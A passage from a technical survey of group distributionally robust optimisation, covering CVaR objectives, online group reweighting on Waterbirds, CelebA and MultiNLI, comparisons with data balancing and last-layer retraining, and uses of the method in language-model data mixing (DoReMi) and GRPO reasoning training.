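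Smoothing the kinks in CVaR involves the same trade-off. *Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) smooths CVaR over the worst fraction α of examples and obtains a constant of L/α + C²/(2λα), which again grows as 1/λ. In *Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues use a different method, the Moreau envelope, to smooth kinked functions of group losses. To reach accuracy ε on the original problem, they set the smoothing parameter in proportion to ε, so their constant grows as 1/ε, and they find that this term dominates their algorithm's complexity.

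### Group losses or single examples

Much of the work on CVaR in machine learning, including that of Levy and colleagues, applies it to the losses of individual examples. The objective is then the mean loss over the worst fraction α of all examples, and it requires no group labels. The group version first averages the loss within each group and then takes the K worst averages.

Group CVaR and CVaR over individual examples can put weight on different data. Suppose two groups are equally large. Every example in the first has a loss of 1, while half of those in the second have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1.8. The second group's mean loss is 0.9, so group CVaR with K = 1 puts all its weight on the first group. CVaR over the worst quarter of examples puts all its weight on the examples in the second group with a loss of 1.8.

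CVaR over examples protects groups that nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its mean loss can't exceed the mean loss over the worst fraction α of examples. Rare groups therefore need a small α. Blond men made up about 0.85% of the CelebA training photographs, so α would have to be 0.0085 or less, and a single photograph could have more than 117 times its ordinary weight. The hardest 0.85% might consist mostly of mislabelled photographs of other people. A small α can also slow training. Levy and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the number of gradients needed in the worst case is of order 1/(αε²), apart from logarithmic factors. At this α, that is over a hundred times the number needed for average-loss training.

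Objectives of this kind have brought some benefit to groups in practice. Levy and colleagues used them to train linear models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without specifying any groups. Accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about four percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by about one. They suggest that gains are likely to be larger when the data contain distinct subgroups.

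In federated learning, *FEDERAGE* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) applies CVaR to the losses of small batches held by clients, which requires one extra number per client. The objective depends on the batch size. With batches of one, it is CVaR over single examples. As the batches grow, each batch mean gets closer to its client's mean, so the objective moves towards a group version. A federated method that uses CVaR may therefore not protect the worst client in the sense of group DRO.

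The choice between groups and examples also determines how hard the objective is to optimise. For single examples, the threshold formula is an expectation of (ℓ(w; z) − s)_+ over examples z, so one random example gives an unbiased subgradient for both w and s. Computing CVaR within each batch instead gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the worst examples are missing from most batches. Levy and colleagues bound this error by a multiple of 1/√(αn) for batches of n examples. The bound is too loose to be informative when αn is near 1, as with batches of 128 and α = 0.0085.

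The CVaR formula for groups contains (ℓ_i(w) − s)_+, where ℓ_i is the mean loss over group i, so there is an expectation inside a nonlinear function. Suppose a group's examples have losses of 0 and 1 equally often, and the threshold s is 0.6. The group's mean loss is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the group should contribute zero. But an algorithm that compares single examples with the threshold computes a contribution of 0.4 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. The KL form has the same difficulty, because the group mean is inside an exponential. Objectives with this structure are called compositional, and a small batch gives a biased gradient for them. An algorithm can reduce the bias with very large batches, or it can keep a running estimate of each group's loss and use that to set the weights.

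## Online group reweighting on photographs and sentence pairs

Group DRO can avoid putting an expectation inside a nonlinear function by treating the group weights p as separate variables. The objective Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(w) is then a weighted mean of losses, and one random example gives unbiased estimates of its gradients in both w and p. Sagawa and colleagues used this approach in a 2019 algorithm that trained large neural networks on photographs and pairs of sentences. Their study made group DRO a standard method for such networks, and researchers have since applied the idea to language-model training.

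### One step of the algorithm

The algorithm usually starts with equal weights. It has one step size for the weights, η_p, and another for the model, η_w, and it repeats four operations:

1. Choose a group i at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one example from it.
2. Multiply p_i by exp(η_p × the example's loss).
3. Divide every weight by the sum of the weights, so that they add up to one again.
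4. Compute the gradient of the example's loss, multiply it by η_w × p_i, and subtract the result from w.

With the earlier losses w² and (w − 1)², suppose training starts at the average-loss solution w = 0.1, with both group weights at 0.5, η_p = 1 and η_w = 0.1. If the first draw picks the second group, whose loss is 0.81, that group's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.81 ≈ 1.12. Dividing both weights by their new sum, 1.62, gives 0.31 and 0.69. The slope of the second loss is −1.8, so w rises by 0.1 × 0.69 × 1.8 ≈ 0.12, to 0.22. If the next draw picks the first group, whose loss is now 0.05, that group's weight rises from 0.31 to 0.32 and w falls by about 0.01. After both steps, w is closer to 0.5, the group DRO solution. It can overshoot that value because the weights depend on past losses as well as current ones.

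The weight p_i is proportional to exp(η_p × the sum of all losses drawn so far from group i), whereas the weights in the KL form depend only on current losses. If one group's loss stays 0.1 above another's and η_p is 0.1, the ratio of their weights grows tenfold after about 230 draws from each. A lasting gap of any size eventually puts nearly all the weight on the worse group, as the plain maximum requires.

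Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm unstable in some settings. It picked the group with the worst average loss at every step, so its weights could jump. The gradual update avoids these jumps. Its training time differed from that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent by less than 5%, because most of the time goes to computing losses and gradients.

### How many examples the convex case needs

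For losses that are convex in w, Sagawa and colleagues prove a bound for the average model, meaning the mean of w over all T steps. Its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible value by an expected error of at most

2N √( 10(B²G² + M² log N) / T ).

Here B is the largest norm allowed for w, G is the steepest slope of any example's loss, and M is the largest loss. The bound does not cover the networks in the experiments, whose losses are nonconvex.

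Because of the factor N in front of the root, reaching error ε takes on the order of N² log N / ε² examples. This factor comes from choosing groups uniformly. To estimate all N group losses without bias from a single example, the analysis multiplies the chosen group's loss by N and sets the others to zero. This makes the estimates up to N times as large, so T has to grow by a factor of N² to average out the extra noise.

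Zhang and colleagues' method draws one example from every group in each round and updates all the weights at once. The estimates are no longer inflated, so the error after T rounds is of order √(log N / T). Each round uses N examples, so reaching error ε takes on the order of N log N / ε² examples, as mentioned earlier. With four groups, ε = 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 153,000 examples for the 2019 algorithm and about 38,000 for this one. With a hundred groups, the second bound is a hundred times smaller than the first.

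An algorithm can also achieve this with one example per step, if it draws the example from group i with probability p_i. The model then takes an ordinary gradient step, because the sampling already applies the weights. Updating the weights is harder, since each step reveals the loss of only one group. Statisticians call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who sees the payout only of the slot machine just played. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, use a solution from that field and divide the observed loss by p_i. If a group has weight 0.01 and a loss of 0.5, its loss counts as 50 when it is sampled, which happens in about one step in a hundred, so the estimate still averages 0.5.

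Soma and colleagues tested two such algorithms on linear models. On census records of 48,842 people, divided into six groups by race and gender, both converged faster than the 2019 algorithm. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups.

Zhang and colleagues point out a gap in Soma and colleagues' proof. The proof compares the trained model with a mixture of groups fixed in advance, but which group is worst depends on the trained model, and therefore on the random draws. Zhang and colleagues repair this by adding a small constant to the divisor p_i, which biases the estimates slightly but stops them from becoming huge. Their proof gives a bound of N log N / ε² examples, whereas Soma and colleagues had claimed N/ε² for one of their algorithms. It is doubtful that anyone can remove the logarithm in this way, because experts conjecture that this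 is impossible for bandit problems in which the losses react to earlier choices, as they do here.

The lower bound of N/ε² that Soma and colleagues prove does not have this problem. Suppose a model has one parameter w between 0 and 1. For N − 1 of the groups the expected loss is 1/2 + δ(1 − w), and for the last it is 1/2 + δw, where the 1/2 comes from a fair coin toss. The best choice is w = 1/2. Now suppose one of the N − 1 groups has a slightly unfair coin, which raises its expected loss by δ. The best choice becomes w = 1, and every w is at least δ/4 worse than the optimum in one of the two situations. It takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses to tell the unfair coin from a fair one. Any of the N − 1 groups could have the unfair coin, so an algorithm needs on the order of 1/δ² examples from each.

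Sampling groups by weight also helps when training has to protect privacy. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds noise, which makes it hard to tell from the model whether a particular record was in the data. If a group has 1% of the data and a weight of 25%, an algorithm that samples evenly from all the data must multiply that group's gradients by 25, and clipping may undo the multiplication. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, therefore sample each batch according to the group weights and set a separate maximum length for each group. They report substantially higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss of average accuracy. The weights still follow the exponential rule, with noise added to the losses.

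The convex bounds assume a supply of fresh examples from every group. Zhang and colleagues partly relax this assumption for groups of unequal size. They take larger batches from larger groups and use each example once, which gives an error for group i of order (1/n_min + 1/√n_i) log N, where n_i is the number of examples in the group and n_min is the number in the smallest group. Neural networks are usually trained on the same examples many times. A bound on the worst-group loss then applies to the loss on those examples, and the loss on new ones can be far higher.

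### Three datasets with a misleading cue

Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which a cue irrelevant to the task usually predicts the right label. Each combination of label and cue is a group.

They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

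In CelebA the cue is gender. Besides the 1,387 blond men, the training set has 22,880 blond women, 71,629 dark-haired women and 66,874 dark-haired men.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The cue is a negation word in the second sentence ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"), and 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. In the smallest of the six groups, the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first. This group contains 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

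Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the photographs and BERT, a language model, on the sentence pairs. Both had been pretrained on other large datasets. One set of runs continued until the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, which took 300 passes over Waterbirds, 50 over CelebA and 20 over MultiNLI. Another set stopped early, after one pass over the photographs and three over the sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group of the test set, in per cent.

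| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, to convergence | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Comparing the two early-stopped rows exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. On Waterbirds, they differ by 79 percentage points in worst-group accuracy, but average-loss training has learned little beyond the background after a single pass, so it is not a realistic baseline for the worst group. Compared with the converged average-loss models, group DRO gains 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA, where the early-stopped comparison gives 63. On MultiNLI, it gains about 12 points over either baseline. The loss in average accuracy is also larger when measured against the converged models, with drops from 97.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds,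 from 94.8% to 91.8% on CelebA and from 82.5% to 81.4% on MultiNLI.

### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to reweight

On CelebA, both converged networks classified at least 99.9% of every training group correctly but only 41.1% of the worst test group. A network this large can memorise 1,387 blond men without learning to recognise blond hair on other men. Once every training example has almost no loss, the largest group loss and the average loss are both near zero, and the same model is optimal for both objectives. The algorithm also comes to a halt, because multiplying a group's weight by the exponential of a near-zero loss barely changes it, and the gradients being weighted are close to zero.

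Waterbirds is a partial exception. Group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group test accuracy there, compared with 60.0% for average-loss training, although both fitted every training image. Many different networks can fit the same data perfectly, and the group weights influence which one training produces.

Group DRO has much more effect when something prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Early stopping can do this, as can a strong penalty on the squared size of the parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The network then has to make errors on some training examples, and the objective determines which. With the strong penalty, average-loss training classified 35.7% of the worst training group correctly on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA, while group DRO classified 97.5% and 93.4%. Group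 DRO kept most of this accuracy on new photographs, scoring 84.6% and 86.7% on the worst group, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for average-loss training. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

### An allowance for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds the loss was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore leave the smallest group worse off on new images. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding an allowance to each group's training loss:

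min_w max_i [ training loss of group i + C/√n_i ].

The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, many of which shrink at that rate as the number of examples grows, and C is a constant that the designer tunes. With C = 2, the value that worked best on Waterbirds, the allowance is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. If these two groups tie for worst once the allowance is added, the smaller group's training loss is 0.23 lower. In the algorithm, the allowance enters the exponent of the weight update but does not change the gradient of the loss. It would have no effect in average-loss training, just as subtracting b_i in the excess-loss objective would have none.

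The allowance raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group is 25 times larger than Waterbirds' smallest, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Too large a C does harm, as at C = 4, where accuracy rose for waterbirds on land but fell for landbirds on land.

A group's training examples can also misrepresent the group because conditions have changed since they were collected, and no formula based on n_i can account for that. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, guard against such changes by shifting each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty on the distance shifted. They then apply the exponential weight update to the losses on the shifted examples.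 The method requires several extra gradient computations per example.

### Balancing the data instead

A much simpler approach is to give every group equal, fixed influence. Sagawa and colleagues did this by sampling every group equally often, and tuned all the methods over the same range of penalties and stopping times. Equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below both average-loss training at 66.4% and group DRO at 77.7%, and seemed to give the rare groups too much emphasis.

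For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always leads to the group DRO solution, but the weights need not be equal, and finding them amounts to solving the group DRO problem. For nonconvex losses, such weights may not exist, as in the earlier tanh example.

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, argued more strongly for balancing. They tried 50 random settings for each method, including different learning rates and batch sizes, and ran each five times. They also tested subsampling, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. A fourth dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones whether or not they mention a group such as women or Muslims. The methods' worst-group test accuracies, with standard deviations, were as follows.

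| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Much of the gain that seemed to come from the group DRO objective in the 2019 study can be achieved by carefully tuning average-loss training. On Waterbirds, tuning alone brought average-loss training to 85.5%, compared with 60.0% for the converged model in that study. This reduces group DRO's advantage from 26 points to less than two, which is within the noise. On CelebA, the advantage shrinks from 47 points to seven.

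Subsampling did as well as group DRO on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds it kept 56 images from each of the four groups, 224 in all, and discarded the other 4,571. It was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass over the data compared with 39, and depended less on regularisation. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did not allow early stopping or strong penalties, group DRO lost 10.3 points on average and subsampling lost 1.5. They conclude that either these benchmarks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the additional data.

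MultiNLI is the only dataset on which the methods that use group labels differed significantly, with group DRO leading by more than eight points. The result agrees with the 2019 study, so it probably isn't an accident of tuning. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are too weak a cue to justify balancing. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling discards 96% of the data to remove a cue that matters in few cases, whereas group DRO raises a group's weight only as much as its losses require. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture, and a single dataset cannot confirm it.

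### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network makes a prediction by combining the features computed by earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that average-loss training learns the right features and goes wrong mainly in how this layer combines them. They trained a network on their own version of Waterbirds, where it scored 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, which showed that it had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background. The same change raised the score of a network trained without any birds on the wrong background from 38.4% to 94%.

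Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the trained network and refits only the last layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large. This is logistic regression, so it takes minutes, and it needs group labels only for the held-out examples. They report that it matches or beats the best existing methods, including group DRO. The approach fails if the network hasn't learned the relevant features. On artificial images in which a simple digit predicted the label perfectly, refitting could not recover the harder feature, the difference between cars and trucks.

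Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why this works. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in the training set and the held-out set separately. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. Earlier studies had suggested that retraining had a separate benefit, because they found gains even when the two sets were equally unbalanced. At any given ratio, retraining performed much like ordinary training on data with that ratio. Last-layer retraining is therefore mostly a way to balance the data with little compute, and like other balancing methods, it can lower worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, making the groups equal lowered worst-group accuracy, and in the paper's test of standard balancing methods, average-loss training did better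 than every version of last-layer retraining.

Exact balance may not be necessary. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) tested four last-layer methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, replacing the usual held-out set with an unbalanced one of the same size. Worst-group accuracy stayed the same or improved. This matters when examples from the rarest group are expensive to collect.

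Other results favour training the whole network. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that deep feature reweighting could help the worst group on medical data but left the model susceptible to misleading cues. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO usually gained more than deep feature reweighting, probably because it can change every layer and use the entire training set. Two other correction methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD, generally gained more than either. On one artificial dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on the minority groups from almost zero to about half but lowered it somewhat on the majority.

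*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy of 65.4% on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA when group DRO adjusts only the last layer. The published values for training the whole network are 91.4% and 88.9%. The gap is weak evidence that the other layers matter, because the frozen features came from a deliberately simple training setup and the test data differed. The paper's other methods also fell well short of their published values.

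The objection therefore holds for data like Waterbirds and CelebA, where the cue is strong and a pretrained network already has the right features. Balancing is a sensible first attempt there because it takes less compute and is about as accurate. Group DRO has a clear advantage on MultiNLI, and the 2026 comparisons give some reason to prefer it to retraining the last layer when the features need to change.

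### Missing and imperfect group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and labelling 162,770 photographs by hand is expensive. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether rough labels would suffice. On CelebA they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which produced 64 groups instead of four. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for average-loss training with the same strong penalty. A related attribute can preserve most of the benefit if someone knows what the misleading cue is.

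Some methods don't use group labels in training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that sampling each class (blond and dark hair, for example) equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 76.2%, averaged over the four datasets. Just Train Twice, a more elaborate method that retrains with extra copies of the examples a first model got wrong, reached 74.1%. Group DRO with full group labels reached 80.5%.

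Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, applies a similar idea to the last layer. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γq), where q is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label, and also corrects for class sizes. With γ = 4, an example with q = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with q = 0.9. Since the network's errors are concentrated in the minority groups, this shifts weight towards them, and Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR succeeds mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. They expect no last-layer method without group labels to do better than deep feature reweighting, which uses those labels. In the *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* experiments with the original held-out sets, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7% with AFR and 87.5% with deep feature reweighting.

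Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also used group labels to choose the settings and stopping time of every method in their main comparison, picking those with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO, from 78.8% to 68.4% for subsampling, and from 76.2% to 63.1% for class balancing. A designer who can obtain only a few group labels should therefore use them for the validation set.

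## Group reweighting in language-model training

Developers pretrain language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books and computer code, and must decide how much of each to use. They face a similar choice later, when they train a model to reason by having it attempt problems of very unequal difficulty. The sources or kinds of problem can serve as groups, and several methods set the groups' weights with the exponential rule from the image studies. Language-model training differs from those studies in that pretraining usually shows the model each example only once, the final model may learn from a fixed mix chosen with a smaller model, and the groups can change during training.

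### Choosing the sources for pretraining

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose a mix of sources instead of training the final model with it. Their main dataset was the Pile, 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources in proportions that its creators had set by judgement. The method has three stages:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on excess loss, here the proxy's loss minus the reference model's. Average the source weights over all training steps.
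3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on text sampled with the averaged weights.

The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion, so the first two stages took only 8% as much computation as the third.

This excess loss is a rougher measure than the excess over the lowest loss attainable on each source. If the default mix contains too little of a source, the reference model has a high loss on it, which makes the proxy's excess loss look small. The algorithm also sets negative differences to zero for each token (a word or part of a word) before averaging. If the proxy's loss is 1 higher than the reference's on half the tokens and 1 lower on the rest, the average difference is zero, but the algorithm records an excess of 0.5.

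Even so, the new mix worked well. It raised the share of Pile-CC, a source of web pages, from 11% to 61%. Compared with the default mix, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 percentage points in average accuracy on five language tasks and reached the default mix's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Its loss per token fell from 1.71 to 1.46 on the worst source and from 1.64 to 1.40 on average. Loss fell on all 22 sources, including those whose share had shrunk. On photographs, group DRO had lowered average accuracy somewhat to help the worst group, but here it seems to have found a mix that was better for every source.

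The proxy itself did worse than ordinary training. In a test where all models had 1 billion parameters, the proxy's loss on its worst source was 2.11, compared with 1.94 for an ordinary model trained on the default mix and 1.92 for one trained on text sampled by the averaged weights. The proxy did not beat the default-mix model on any of the 22 sources. The reference model is also an ordinary model trained on the default mix, and its excess loss is zero by definition, so the proxy did worse than the reference model even on the objective that group DRO minimises. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying losses by the weights works less well than sampling text in proportion to them.

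The convex theory doesn't cover the third stage either. Its guarantee applies to the average of the models from the group DRO run, but DoReMi discards those models and keeps only the average of the group weights. For convex losses, the group DRO solution minimises the average loss under some fixed group weights, but other models may minimise it too. For example, suppose a model's only parameter is w, which lies between 0 and 1, and the two group losses are w and 1 − w. The group DRO solution is w = 0.5, with equal group weights. With these weights, every w has an average loss of 0.5, so ordinary training could stop at w = 0, where the second group's loss is 1.

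### Later tests of DoReMi

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, compared DoReMi with giving every source equal weight. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources, and DoReMi did better on three and worse on three. On a combination of web pages, code and Wikipedia, average perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) was 48.5 with DoReMi and 41.6 with equal weights. These results measure average performance, which group DRO doesn't target but which was the main argument for DoReMi.

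Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to how DoReMi updates its weights. The update rests on the implicit assumption that training on one source lowers the loss on that source alone, but text from one source often helps with another. Their method estimates these cross-effects during training, and it beat equal weights on all six combinations, though only by 0.27 perplexity points on average.

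Yuan, Lei and colleagues tested DoReMi on 17 sources from the Pile in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (July 2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens with each method's weights. DoReMi again beat weights set by people, averaging 47.9% accuracy on 13 benchmarks against 45.8%, but a model apparently trained on Pile-CC alone scored 47.8%. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which learns a probability distribution over mixes, scored 48.5% and used about 1/87 of DoReMi's computation to find its weights.

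They also plotted DoReMi's weights during training and found that the weights oscillated widely instead of settling. They attribute this to training in a single pass, where each batch brings new text and the measured loss of a source therefore keeps jumping. The plot can't show that the single pass caused the oscillation.

The convex bounds assume fresh examples, so seeing each example once fits them better than the 300 passes over Waterbirds did. The bounds apply to averages over training and allow the weights to fluctuate along the way. In practice, noisy weights need a long run before their average is reliable.

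### Sorting problems by difficulty during training

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. It subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and one attempt in four succeeds, that attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. (The "group" in GRPO's name is the set of attempts at one problem, not a group in the sense of group DRO.)

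Ordinary GRPO draws problems uniformly and gives each the same number of attempts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, change this with two separate methods, Prompt-GDRO and Rollout-GDRO. Both first sort the problems into ten bins by the model's success rate, from bin 0 for rates below 10% to bin 9 for rates of 90% or more. A visit to a problem counts as a success if at least one of eight attempts is correct, and the rate is averaged over recent visits. A problem changes bins only when its rate crosses a boundary by a set margin, so small fluctuations don't move it back and forth.

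Nobody has to label the problems, but the bins are crude early in training. After one visit, a problem's average can only be 0 or 1, and a first pass over the 14,100 training problems takes about 55 steps at 256 problems per step.

Prompt-GDRO then keeps a score for each bin, a moving average of the bin's mean GRPO loss. The bin's weight is exp(0.65 × score), up to a cap of 15, and the algorithm multiplies each attempt's advantage by the weight of its bin. Panaganti and colleagues often describe the weights as sampling probabilities, but the algorithm takes larger steps on problems from heavily weighted bins rather than drawing them more often.

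Because the scores track recent losses instead of summing all past ones, the weights resemble those of the KL form with λ = 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54. A bin that scores 1 higher than another gets only 1.9 times its weight. With ten bins, the KL value can differ from the largest bin loss by as much as 1.54 × log 10 ≈ 3.5, so the method uses a heavily softened version of the worst-group objective.

### A loss that says little about difficulty

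The GRPO loss is a poor guide to which problems are hard. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, point out that it can be zero both when every attempt fails and when every attempt succeeds, because all the advantages are then zero. The same difficulty arises when results are mixed, because the advantages for any one problem sum to zero. If one attempt in four succeeds, for example, its advantage is 1.73 and each failure's is −0.58, which sum to zero apart from rounding. Until the model is updated from the version that produced the attempts, the mean loss is therefore zero whether one attempt in four succeeded or three did, except for a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

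In the later part of training, Prompt-GDRO gave most weight to bins 6 to 8, whose problems the model solved on 60% to 90% of visits, rather than to the hardest problems. Panaganti and colleagues call this region the reasoning frontier, where the model learns most efficiently. For the smallest model, bin 0, the hardest, still held about 45% of the problems at the last step.

Putting more weight on bin 0 would have achieved little, because when all attempts at a problem fail, their advantages are zero and remain zero at any weight. Concentrating on problems that the model sometimes solves is a reasonable curriculum, but it doesn't train for the worst-performing group.

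### More attempts for some problems

Rollout-GDRO varies the number of attempts per problem between 2 and 12, with a target average of 4, and leaves the group weights unchanged. It applies a penalty to each attempt and raises the penalty whenever the average exceeds 4.

Giving bins different numbers of attempts can reduce gradient noise without increasing the total number of attempts. If the gradient from a single attempt in bin b has variance v_b, averaging n_b attempts reduces the variance to about v_b/n_b. For a fixed total, the noise is lowest when n_b is proportional to √v_b. Suppose two bins are equally common and have variances of 1 and 9. Four attempts in each give a mean variance of 1.25, while two in the first and six in the second give 1.0.

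This calculation doesn't require convex losses. The allocation maximises an average over the bins, weighted by their share of the problems. It involves no maximum over mixtures, so it isn't group DRO in the usual sense. The controller in the experiments chose the numbers from estimated losses, so the square-root rule explains why the method might help but doesn't describe exactly what the controller did.

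### Gains on average and for the worst group

Panaganti and colleagues trained Qwen3-Base open language models of three sizes on the DAPO collection of mathematics problems. The table gives the overall percentage chance that at least one of eight attempts at a test problem was correct.

| Parameters | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
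| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

The reported gains are relative improvements of 9% to 13%, or between five and seven percentage points. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run and are given without margins of error. Rollout-GDRO did about as well as Prompt-GDRO despite having no worst-group objective, which suggests that the benefit comes from focusing training on informative problems rather than from protecting a worst group.

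Prompt-GDRO raised the accuracy of single attempts by an average of 3.3 to 5.5 points across six benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics competition where every model had its lowest score, the gain was 1.5 to 1.7 points, which was the smallest or close to the smallest of the six.

Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a smaller study, which they describe as a toy validation, on another set of mathematics problems called MATH. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. This is evidence of a worst-group gain, but it doesn't show that the hardest bin improved in the main experiments. The groups in the smaller study can't have been the ten difficulty bins, because Prompt-GDRO kept about 24 groups active.

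### Which guarantees survive

Assuming convex losses and fixed groups, Panaganti and colleagues prove a bound for Prompt-GDRO's average model that is similar to the bound for the 2019 algorithm. They acknowledge that neural networks violate the convexity assumption and present the theorem as an idealised picture.

The experiments also violate several other conditions of the theorem. The theorem requires unbiased estimates of the group losses, but the experiments divided each bin's loss by its share of the batch, so the rarer of two bins with equal mean loss got the more extreme score. The theorem's weights accumulate all past losses, whereas the algorithm uses a moving average. The reported models are single checkpoints, not averages over training.

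The changing bins are a more fundamental problem, because they leave no fixed worst-group objective to minimise. Suppose bin 0 contains two problems with success rates of 2% and 9%, an average of 5.5%. Training raises the rates to 4% and 12%, so the second problem moves to bin 1. The average in bin 0 is now 4%, which makes the worst group look worse even though the model improved on both problems. By definition, the measured success rate in bin 0 stays near or below 10% however good the model becomes. Progress can instead be measured by the number of problems left in the bin, or by accuracy on groups fixed in advance.

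### Fixed tasks and rewards in place of losses

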